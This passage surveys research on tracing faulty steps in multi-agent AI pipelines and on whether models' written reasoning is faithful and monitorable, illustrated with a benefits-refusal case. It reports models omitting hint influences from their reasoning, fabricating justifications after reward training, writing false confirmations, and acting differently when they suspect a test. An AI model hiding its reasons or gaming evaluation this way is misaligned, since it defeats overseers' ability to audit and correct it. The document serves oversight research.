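3. It screens these suspects. A step that turned valid inputs into a wrong output is the generator of the bad data, and steps that merely used it are propagators (the carriers in the benefit case). If a later step put an error right, the earlier step bears no responsibility for it.

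If agents get stuck in a loop, CHIEF checks whether the planner kept giving the same instruction despite errors. If so, it attributes the failure to the planner. If the planner tried new approaches and the agent carrying them out kept failing, it attributes the failure to that agent.

In the benefit case, CHIEF would trace the figure back from the refusal. Steps 4, 3 and 2 all received 24,000, but step 1 received a scan that showed 2,400, so CHIEF would correctly identify step 1 as the generator of the false figure. Step 2 would look like an ordinary propagator unless the graph tracked the low-confidence mark through the pipeline as a separate piece of data. If it did, step 2 would also count as a generator, because it introduced the false certainty.

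EMFA, a method from Liao and colleagues, starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back through everything that fed into it. A model then goes through these steps in chronological order and notes where each deviation was introduced, passed on, transformed or corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Each search proposes up to two candidates, and a model judges which of them would have made the run succeed if corrected. EMFA doesn't re-run the pipeline to test this judgment, so the result is an informed opinion.

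When several corrections seem able to save the run, EMFA applies what the paper calls responsibility-boundary principles, which separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that carried it out, passed it on or revealed it. EMFA treats a later wrong step as merely carrying the error unless that step adds a new error, substantially changes the old one or makes an important decision about how to continue. Step 4 could fall under that last exception. But because the method has a built-in preference for the origin, its results aren't independent evidence that origins are to blame.

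In the tests, tracing seemed to account for most of EMFA's accuracy. Without it, EMFA found the right step in only 1.7% of long logs, compared with 32.8% for the full version. Replacing GPT-4o with newer open models also lowered accuracy, from 50% to about 40% on short logs. The prompts may suit GPT-4o particularly well, in which case an office that used another model should expect lower accuracy.

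### Changing one step and running it again

Reading can only suggest that a correction would have saved the run. Confirming it requires making the correction and running the pipeline again. This is easy in the benefits office. An engineer can look at the scan, replace step 1's output with 2,400, and watch the application go through. They can then restore the wrong figure, keep the mark in the summary, and see whether step 3 pauses. One such test per step would identify every decisive error.

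Systems of language-model agents are harder to test because the same input can lead to different results. If an uncorrected run succeeds 20% of the time, a useless correction would also appear to work in one test out of five. If the engineer runs the test three times and accepts the correction only if every run succeeds, a useless correction would pass less than 1% of the time, but each repetition requires another full run.

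Chen and colleagues used replays that improved step accuracy only slightly. They compared the three steps after a correction with a model's prediction of what the corrected step would produce. They did not run the tasks to the end, partly because, in their experience, many tasks failed for reasons built into the system, so a run could fail again even after a good correction. They acknowledge that their method tests local responsibility and does not prove that the correction would have saved the run. When a failure is built into the system, there may be no step that meets the definition of a decisive error, even with better replay tools.

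FAMAS, another method from 2025, replays a failed task many times and looks for statistical patterns. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it found the step where the error entered in 41.4% of long logs when given the correct answer to the task, the best figure in their table, but in 23.8% of short ones. It also used about eight times as much text as CHIEF on the long logs.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

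The 14.2% figure, often the only one that people remember, is out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted five recent commercial models to find the errors in Who&When. The table shows the results, in percent, for methods that were not given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
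|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, all at once (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o, binary search (Zhang and colleagues) | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Causal graph (Wang and colleagues) | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| Error propagation (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
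| Best prompted model (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7 | 52.4 | 82.1 | 39.3 |

In 2025, GPT-4o with a simple prompt did worse than guessing at finding the step where the error entered in short logs. The best prompted models now find it in about half of short logs and two-fifths of long ones. The last row combines three models. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at finding the step in short logs, Opus 4.8 was best at finding it in long logs, and Opus 5 was best at finding the agent responsible.

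The test sets were small. Zheng and colleagues do not give their size, but the percentages fit 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark, presumably because they needed the other half for training. On that reading, 52.4% is 33 logs out of 63, and 39.3% is 11 out of 28. The usual 95% range of uncertainty runs from about 40% to 64% for the short logs and from 24% to 58% for the long ones. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long logs by a single log. The lead of Liao and colleagues over the causal graph on long logs amounts to two logs out of 58. Such differences cannot show which method is better, although the improvement since 2025 is too large to be an accident of this kind. (Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of its labels in training, which would flatter them.)

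Methods from later in 2025 report much higher accuracy than 14.2%. GraphTracer, a specially trained model that was given the correct answer, reportedly reached 50% on short logs. But Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce GraphTracer, FAMAS and two other methods and could not match their published results, so those scores deserve less weight than independently confirmed ones.

### What the models encode

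The main claim of Zheng and colleagues is that models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. They took seven small open models, with between half a billion and 7 billion parameters, and recorded the numbers inside each model as it finished reading each step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that turns those numbers *x* into a score

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*,

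where *x* is first put on a standard scale. Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that faulty steps get high scores. In a new log, the step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

The probes found the faulty step more often than prompting did for every model, on short and long logs. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt found 14.3% of the faulty steps in short logs, while the probe found 47.6%. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

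There is a simpler explanation for some of the probe's advantage over the prompted model. The probe learned from labelled failures in the same benchmark, while the prompted model had no examples. In Magentic-One, the responsible steps are concentrated early in the run, and some agents fail much more often than others. A probe could learn that early steps by the web-browsing agent are usually responsible without detecting any mistake. Comparing the probe with the same kind of classifier trained only on the step's position and the agent's name would show how much this matters. The researchers also tried probes at two places in every layer of each model. If they chose the best place by its test results, the scores would be inflated further.

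A second experiment further supports the claim. The researchers identified the parts of the model that attend most to the faulty step and used them to steer the parts that write the answer, a method they called grafting. Grafting raised step accuracy above every prompting method for all seven models, but usually not to the probe's level. The researchers still used labelled failures to choose the parts, so the objection partly applies here too.

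Zheng and colleagues also say that larger models are not reliably better at this task. That is true among the seven small models, which found at most 22% of the faulty steps in short logs and 11% in long ones when prompted step by step. The five commercial models found 43% to 52% in short logs and 25% to 39% in long ones. The best probe found 47.6% and 28.6%, less than the best commercial model found with an ordinary prompt. For an office that wants to find errors today, using a stronger model is the easier option.

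### Does asking for one answer explain the low scores?

The low scores on Who&When come from requiring a single answer, not from any weakness of the models, according to In and colleagues. They ran each model three times on MP-Bench, combined its answers into a ranking, and compared that with the experts' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking.

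These scores use a measure called nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives most weight to the top places. It is much more forgiving than a test with one right answer. Suppose the experts give step 1 three votes, step 4 two and step 2 one, and a model ranks step 4 first, step 1 second and step 2 third. The simpler version of nDCG counts the votes for the model's first choice in full, divides those for its second by about 1.58 and divides those for its third by 2. The model's total is 2 + 3/1.58 + 1/2, or about 4.39, and a perfect ranking would get 4.76, so the model scores 0.92, whereas it would score zero on a test that accepts only step 1.

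MP-Bench labels every wrong action instead of only the decisive error, uses a different measure, and was mostly run on newer models. A high score on it therefore does not show that the models could do the old task all along. The researchers do not report how often the same models find a single agreed step in the same logs, which they would need to do to separate the effects of these changes.

Other results count against their claim. Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o and accepted only one answer, but they found the step where the error entered in 50% of short logs, compared with about 15% for simple prompts. Newer models did about as well with a prompt. If accepting only one answer had caused most of the failures in 2025, a better method or model could not have removed so many of them.

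The claim may still hold for many of the remaining failures. When experts disagree before discussion, a model can get no credit for an answer that one of them would have defended. The MP-Bench experts could settle this by also naming one decisive step in each log. If most of a model's misses matched a step that some expert had named, the low scores would be due more to the benchmark than to the model.

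On MP-Bench, running three different models once each gave better rankings than running one model three times, a finding engineers can use whether or not the larger claim is true. The best combinations scored 0.50 on long logs and 0.82 on short ones. Outputs from different companies' models differed more than outputs from repeated runs of one model, so each model could detect things the others missed.

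### Enough for debugging, not for punishment

None of these studies sets a minimum acceptable accuracy for a tool, and the right minimum depends on what happens after a wrong answer.

Suppose an engineer debugging a pipeline needs 27 minutes to find the faulty step unaided, as the Who&When experts did on average, and 5 minutes to check a tool's suggestion. A correct suggestion spares the engineer the 27-minute search, and a wrong one adds 5 minutes to it. The tool therefore saves time on average if it is right in more than 5/27 of cases, or about 19%. The best current methods are well above that, but GPT-4o with a simple prompt was below it, at least if only the exact step counts. A near miss is often useful too. On long logs, GPT-4o came within five steps of the mistake in 43% of cases when it read everything at once, and an engineer who is looking at the right part of the log may then find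 the mistake.

Many uncertain answers can also add up to a useful one. Zhang and colleagues counted which agent each method identified most often as the source of failure across the long logs, and for all three methods it was correctly the web-browsing agent. A manager deciding which component to improve needs this kind of total. However, totals only cancel out errors that point in different directions. Barrak's algorithm attributes every failure it cannot assign elsewhere to the planner, so it would be just as wrong about the planner after a thousand failures.

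A sanction, such as a fine, a lost contract or a warning on a clerk's record, harms somebody if the answer is wrong. Let *w* be the harm of punishing the wrong owner and *m* the harm of letting the right one go. Punishing someone is justified only if the probability that they are responsible is greater than

*w*/(*w* + *m*).

If punishing the wrong owner is nine times as bad as failing to punish the right one, the office should punish only when it is at least 90% sure it has the right one. The best accuracy is 52% for identifying the exact step and 82% for identifying the agent, the latter on 28 long logs. At 82%, the office would punish the wrong owner in almost one case out of five. It would also need the probability for each case, which may be much lower than the average if the log is long or the mistake came early.

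The office mainly needs to know who owns the step where the error entered, because sanctions fall on owners, not on steps or agents. If the office controls steps 2 to 5, a tool that confuses step 2 with step 4 still identifies the right organisation. None of the benchmarks measures how often a method finds the right owner, but in a pipeline with only two or three owners, that rate could be much higher than the rate for finding the right step.

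The main obstacle is how each benchmark defines the step at fault, and better accuracy would not change that. In the benefit case, a tool that scored 100% on Who&When would name step 1 every time and leave out the clerk, who had 60 seconds, a link to the scan and instructions to open it. A tool with a perfect score on TraceElephant would name the clerk's step instead. Both tools would be working correctly, and the provider and the clerk would each have a good reason to object. Who&When's definition ignores duties, so its result can't establish that the provider neglected one. The clerk's step is named under TraceElephant because its definition moves all the blame to the last person with a duty, which doesn't show that the provider did its job. If the office wants to penalise anyone, it can use a tool to choose which entries to read first and rerun the suspect steps to test them, but a person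 then has to ask what each owner could see and was supposed to do.

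## Checking the reasoning a model writes down

An auditor can see what information a step received by looking at its input, but finding out why the step produced its output is harder. If a language model carried out the step, the obvious place to look is its intermediate reasoning, provided the office stored it. The auditor then has to check separately whether each statement in that text is correct and whether the text reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers call the second property faithfulness.

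Written reasoning can be correct without being faithful to how the model made its decision, and vice versa. A model might refuse an application because of the applicant's postcode and then write a correct paragraph about income limits. Another might mistakenly use an income limit of 2,000, write that down, and refuse someone who earns 2,400 for that reason.

Researchers usually call the parts of a model's written reasoning "steps". "Lines" is clearer here, because the whole text belongs to one step of the pipeline.

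### Finding the first wrong line

Developers can train a model on whether its final answer was right, or on a judgement of every line of its reasoning. The second method is called process supervision, and a model that learns to make these judgements is a process reward model. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one from a small mathematics model. They replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that classifies a line as correct or incorrect, then trained the model on PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had labelled the lines.

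Human labels are expensive, so some developers estimate them. For a verifier called Math-Shepherd, they had a model finish the solution many times from a given line and scored the line by the results:

score of a line = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations.

This score partly measures the model that writes the continuations. It can also be high for wrong lines that happen to lead to right answers. Suppose an applicant earns 5,000 and the scan reader reports 50,000. The refusal is correct, so a line that repeats the false figure would get a high score.

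ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong line in a solution to a mathematics problem. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models. Three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the earliest error in each. If they disagreed, the researchers brought in up to two more. They dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Even among the faulty solutions they kept from the hardest set, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8%.

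A verifier's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions, *a*, and its accuracy on correct ones, *b*:

*F*₁ = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*).

A verifier that never objects is right about every correct solution but scores zero because it catches no errors. In 2024, Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5 out of 100, and the model trained on human labels averaged 56.5. GPT-4o, given only a prompt, reached 61.9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini reached 87.9. Current models can probably do better.

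Human judgements of individual lines still seem to matter for specialised verifiers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) presents a verifier that estimates the probability that each partial solution is valid and marks the first line where that probability falls below 0.5. It beat an ordinary process reward model trained in the same set-up by 9.2%. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more line-by-line supervision, had the best overall result, and a verifier trained on automatically generated labels did very badly.

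An office should not expect a verifier's benchmark score to carry over to its own files. About two-thirds of the solutions in ProcessBench contain an error, whereas most texts in the office's files would not. Suppose a verifier correctly classifies 90% of faulty texts and 90% of sound ones, and 2% of texts are faulty. Out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 180 of the 200 faulty ones and 980 sound ones, so about 84% of its warnings would be false.

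Checking only the final decision is not a good substitute for checking the reasoning. In the hardest ProcessBench set, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% in the grade-school set.

### Valid lines after a false one

In one ProcessBench solution, the task is to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then uses cos *θ* = cos(180° − *θ*), which is false because the right-hand side needs a minus sign, to get cos(−28°). The next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is correct but leads towards 28, when the answer is 152.

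The last line could be called correct because it follows from the line before and states a true identity, or incorrect because it belongs to a solution that has already gone wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by asking only for the first error. An auditor who needs to judge later lines can check separately whether each one follows from what came before and whether it is true.

If a language model carried out step 3 in the benefit case, it might have written: "The summary gives a monthly income of 24,000. The limit is 3,000. 24,000 is above 3,000, so the application fails." A verifier that has only the summary would find no error, because the error was already in the summary, the first line reports it accurately, and the rest follows. A verifier with the scan would flag the first line if it treated that line as a claim about the applicant. A high ProcessBench score is weak evidence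 that a verifier would catch this kind of error, because a mathematics problem comes with all the facts needed to solve it.

### Planting a hint

To test whether reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know something about the cause of an answer without relying on the model's own account. The usual solution is to supply a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
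2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. In those cases only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of acknowledged influences divided by the number of influences.

The method comes from earlier work, and its best-known result is from an Anthropic study published in April 2025. The researchers used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not a sign of an honest one.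 In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. According to Young, the models then mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) adds that they often made up a false justification instead.

Young repeated the hint test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

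These rates depend heavily on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as his main judge and compared it with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Acknowledged, Claude as judge (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 |
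| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by one method and seventh by the other. Part of the reason is that a model can mention the professor without relying on the professor's opinion. Young asked the judges whether the answer depended on the hint, while a keyword search counts any mention. He also cut the reasoning shown to the judges to 4,000 characters, although one model typically wrote more than 3,800 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), or perhaps 15,000 characters, so the judges could have missed some acknowledgements.

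DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a more lenient judge. The difference between 25% in 2025 and 69.7% in 2026 is therefore not good evidence of progress.

The comparison between kinds of hint is more useful, because Young applied the same judge to all of them. Models acknowledged using an answer obtained through unauthorised access in 79.4% of cases, but an expert's opinion in only 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. This is a problem for pipelines, where a step is most likely to be unduly influenced by the conclusion of an earlier step. If step 4 confirms a refusal mainly because step 3 has already refused, its written reasoning may well not mention that.

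How much should an auditor conclude from silence? Let *q* be the probability, before reading the text, that some factor influenced the decision, and let *a* be the rate at which the model acknowledges such influences. If the model never reports an influence that wasn't there, the probability after finding no mention is

*q*(1 − *a*) / (*q*(1 − *a*) + 1 − *q*).

If an auditor's suspicion starts at 50%, silence lowers it to 9% for Young's most faithful model and 38% for his least faithful. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic measured as 25% faithful, silence lowers it only to 43%, so the auditor learns very little.

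Written reasoning can also omit an influence without being made up. In an article that Exame describes, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning without being named in it. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to consider an answer, and the model might then find an argument for it that does affect its decision.

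A model's written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictory answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. If a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and supports it with a different argument each time, the arguments probably did not produce the answers. Models trained to think at length did better, but not perfectly.

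### Removing a line, or starting again from it

A hint test measures whether the written reasoning leaves something out, while other tests measure whether the model's answer depends on that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and checked whether the answer changed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models often reached the correct answer anyway. The effect of these changes varied a good deal between tasks.

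*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a finer version to 16 recent models. It removes one sentence at a time to see whether the answer changes, shows the model each sentence alone to see whether it is enough to reach the answer, and shuffles the sentences. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time on tests of sentiment and school mathematics. The paper calls such reasoning decorative. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, depended more on what they wrote.

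"Decorative" may be too harsh a word for a sentence whose removal changes nothing, because another sentence can carry the same information. Similarly, correcting only one of the two programs that misread the scan would have changed nothing, but both were at fault. A model may also be able to do an easy task without writing out its reasoning. If an auditor deletes "24,000 is above 3,000" from step 3's reasoning, the model will probably still refuse, because both numbers are in its input. The deleted line may still have accurately described why it refused.

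Another weakness of deleting a line is that later lines may already depend on it. Resampling avoids this by having the model write everything after a chosen point again. Suppose the reasoning at step 4 includes the sentence "The summary has no warning, so there is no need to open the scan." An auditor keeps the text before that sentence, has the model continue 100 times with something else in its place, and counts how often it confirms the refusal. The auditor then repeats the test with the sentence included. If the model confirms 60 times without it and 98 times with it, the sentence raised the chance of confirmation by 38 percentage points, give or take about 10.

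That is much better evidence than a single deletion, but it takes 200 runs for one sentence. It also measures only the sentence's effect after the model had written it. If the word "refused" at the top of the file pushed the model towards both the sentence and the confirmation, resampling from the middle of the text will not reveal it. The auditor would have to change the input instead.

### An explanation, or only evidence

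Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that chain of thought is not an explanation of what a model did, and the test results support them. A refused applicant who is owed an explanation must be given the actual reasons. A chain of thought that omits a decisive influence in a quarter of cases, or in three-quarters, cannot be relied on to provide them.

Korbak and colleagues took a more hopeful view in a paper the same year, which several OpenAI researchers also signed. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, they consider the written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. A program that checks thousands of these texts for signs of trouble can be useful even if it misses many cases.

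The two views are compatible because they concern different uses. They leave open how much a reader gains from the text and whether the gain will last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

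By September OpenAI's assessment had changed. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that auditors needed techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, has to work out what Astra did from the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or both. In some tasks the researchers change something in the input, as in a hint test, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.

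For most lengths of text, monitors did worse when they read Astra's reasoning than when they read Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. Much of the gap closed when the researchers compared texts of similar length, but not all of it. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument. However, Astra's final answers to those questions cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

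An OpenAI study reported by Inc. Russia attributes the loss of transparency between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra to growing capability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing costs. A smaller model that writes at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set for other companies, which might go much further with its looped architecture, a design that lets a model do more computation between words.

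A model has to write down its reasoning only when it cannot do the task otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing down any reasoning. Astra solved half of the competition problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take a person 3.6 minutes, according to results OpenAI published in the system card. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and drew no conclusion about how well Astra can be monitored overall.

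The routine steps of a benefits pipeline, such as comparing an income with a limit, take a person a few seconds. A model needs written reasoning least for tasks like these, so an auditor should expect to learn less from the model's reasoning on them than from its reasoning on a long mathematical proof.

Reading a model's reasoning can even make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports on an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records with a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why detection fell. AISI pointed to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots. Another possibility is that plausible justifications in the reasoning led the monitor to pass violations it would otherwise have flagged.

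This result comes from one simulation and conflicts with the broader tests in OpenAI's system card, where monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. An auditor can allow for both possibilities by having the monitor judge the actions first, recording that verdict, and then letting the reasoning add warnings but never remove them. This would have kept the share of missed violations in the AISI simulation to at most 19%, but it leads to more false alarms.

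### Keeping the text away from the grader

A model's written reasoning loses its value faster if training rewards the model for how that reasoning reads. Suppose the office fine-tunes the model at step 4 and gives extra credit when its reasoning mentions a comparison with the scan. Writing "I compared the scan" earns the credit even if the model never opened the scan, and it takes less effort than opening it. The logs would soon report comparisons that the model may not have made.

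In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommended preventing automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports this and a recommendation to store transcripts so that nobody can alter them later.

OpenAI disclosed that it had broken this rule in some training runs for recent models, where the graders read transcripts that included the reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had damaged monitorability. But the provider has to disclose such grading, because an outsider cannot tell from a model's reasoning whether a grader once rewarded that style of writing.

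### What an outside auditor can obtain

Outsiders often cannot read the full reasoning. OpenAI's *o1 system card* explains that ChatGPT displays a summary of the chain of thought. Summarising is another step, and it can lose information just as step 2 lost the low-confidence mark. If a summary expresses no doubt, an auditor cannot tell whether the model expressed none or the summary left it out.

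A model's final answer can leave out much of what its reasoning mentions. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young did not test summaries, which may keep more of the reasoning than answers do.

Sometimes there is no summary either. AISI had intended to rely on Astra's reasoning summaries for monitoring, but found that up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks when it used the model through the ordinary programming interface.

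Government testers can see more of a model's reasoning, but with conditions. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction is a particular problem because AISI is concerned about shared blind spots, and the obvious remedy is to use a monitor from another company.

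Four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, have the widest access so far, under agreements they signed with OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they can use model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Among other things, Apollo will assess the claim that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

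None of this helps the auditor of a benefits office, because the office is a customer and its auditor will probably see only answers, actions and any summaries it receives. The office can use an open-weight model for the steps it may have to explain, so that it can store all of the model's written reasoning. Or the auditor can set the reasoning aside and test the decision directly, since the first three stages of a hint test need only the model's answers. If changing one item in the input changes the decision, that item mattered, whatever the model wrote about it.

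OpenAI has also released datasets and code from its monitorability tests. Outsiders can use them to repeat much of the work on models whose reasoning they can read, but the release does not give them access to hidden reasoning.

### What steps 3 and 4 might have written

Suppose again that a language model carried out step 3 and wrote that 24,000 is above the limit, so the application fails. This reasoning is valid and matches the decision, so the income probably caused the refusal. Rerunning the step with 2,400 in the summary can test this, just as a rerun can identify a decisive error. If the model still refuses, something else in the summary was enough to cause the refusal, and the written reason was at best incomplete.

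Step 3 never received the low-confidence mark, so its text does not show what the step would have done with the mark. The only way to find out is a rerun with the mark restored.

Step 4 is more interesting because it was meant to be a check. Suppose a model has replaced the clerk and has the same link to the scan, but the trail shows that it did not open it. Its written reasoning could have taken several forms.

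| Step 4's reasoning | What an auditor can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "The refusal fits the summary, so it is confirmed." | The text does not claim a comparison with the scan | Whether the size of the figure had any effect |
| "24,000 is very high for an applicant, but the summary has no warning." | The model could pick out the figure as odd | Whether a warning would have made it open the scan |
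| "The scan also shows 24,000." | The statement did not come from opening the scan | Why the model wrote it |
| Nothing | Almost nothing | Whether it checked the refusal in any way |

The second text is the most informative and the easiest to over-interpret. It suggests that the model confirmed the figure because the mark was missing, which would strengthen the case against the owner of step 2. But a model that wrote this sentence might have confirmed a marked figure too. If the auditor runs the step 50 times with the mark and 50 times without, and the model opens the scan in 45 runs with it and 3 without, the mark clearly matters. If the model rarely opens the scan either way, the missing mark was not the real reason, and the fault lies more with whoever set up the check.

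The third text is false, and the auditor knows this from the record of tool calls, not from any test of faithfulness. That isn't enough to call it a lie, because a model that had learned how confirmations usually read could write the same sentence.

These reruns should look like ordinary files, because a model that recognises a planted error as a test may open the scan during an audit but not when it handles a real application. Exame reports on an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined.

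The reasoning may be better evidence about the owners than about the model. If step 4 had written "very high, but no warning" in hundreds of earlier files, the office would have had a written sign that its checker was recording odd figures and letting them through. This is true whether or not the sentence reflected how the model reached its decision. The head of benefits could not then claim that nobody could have known, and the applicant could fairly ask why no one had read the files.

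## When the trail consists of the agents' own reports

The benefits office runs step 4 itself, so it can read the step's files and rerun it. Suppose instead that a different company runs each of the five steps. After the applicant complains, the office asks all five companies what happened, and each sends the short report that its agent filed at the time. One report reads: "Income unusually high for this benefit. Suspected origin: step 3." The office has no inputs, prompts or tool calls to compare this with.

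### Why there is no shared log

Each company logs its own agents on its own systems and has reasons to keep those logs private, such as protecting trade secrets and other customers' data. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call the result a broken attribution chain, in which every company may have good records but nobody can join them across organisations. The problem starts before a pipeline runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the development of AI systems to a supply chain with many contributors, where accountability is hard to assign without a shared, time-stamped record of changes and approvals.

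Solozobov scored four kinds of decision system on whether they could supply six groups of evidence about a decision. An engine that applies fixed rules could fully supply five of the six, and a system of agents that delegate to each other could supply none. These scores come from analysis, not measurement. The systems differ partly because agents delegate parts of a decision through other companies' commercial interfaces, and the caller usually gets an answer without the record behind it.

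Pipelines that combine agents from several companies are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few of them designed their agents to coordinate even within one organisation.

### A defect planted at a known step

Arslan's experiment, published in September 2026, tested how well an investigator can work from such reports. Six agents run a simulated supply chain. One certifies the raw material, and the others handle manufacture, quality inspection, freight, intake at a distributor and intake at a shop. Separate server programs control what each agent can see, so no agent can look up another company's records. Each agent reports its observations and whether it raised an alarm. If it did, it also names the type of problem and the step where it suspects the problem began.

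Arslan planted one defect in each faulty run, at one of the first five steps, because no agent comes after the sixth to notice a defect there. The defect was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing required document. Each of the 480 basic cases also had a version without the defect, for counting false alarms. With twelve versions of the instructions and five repetitions, this came to 57,600 runs for each of two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

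The program connecting the steps never passed on what an agent had written. It added only the planted defect and a fixed note that the step was complete, so the auditor could learn an agent's opinion only from that agent's report. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it differs from the benefit pipeline, where step 3 worked from step 2's summary.

Before collecting data, Arslan publicly registered the prediction that sharing the duty to flag problems would do more damage as more companies took part. The prediction failed: the estimated effect was 1.1 percentage points for GPT (95% range −3.1 to 5.2) and −1.3 for Claude (−4.1 to 1.5). However many companies took part, agents with sole responsibility were somewhat better at telling defective runs from clean ones than agents who shared it, by 3.8 points for GPT and 5.9 for Claude. But Arslan had not registered a test of that difference,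 and for GPT the difference was clear with only one of three wordings.

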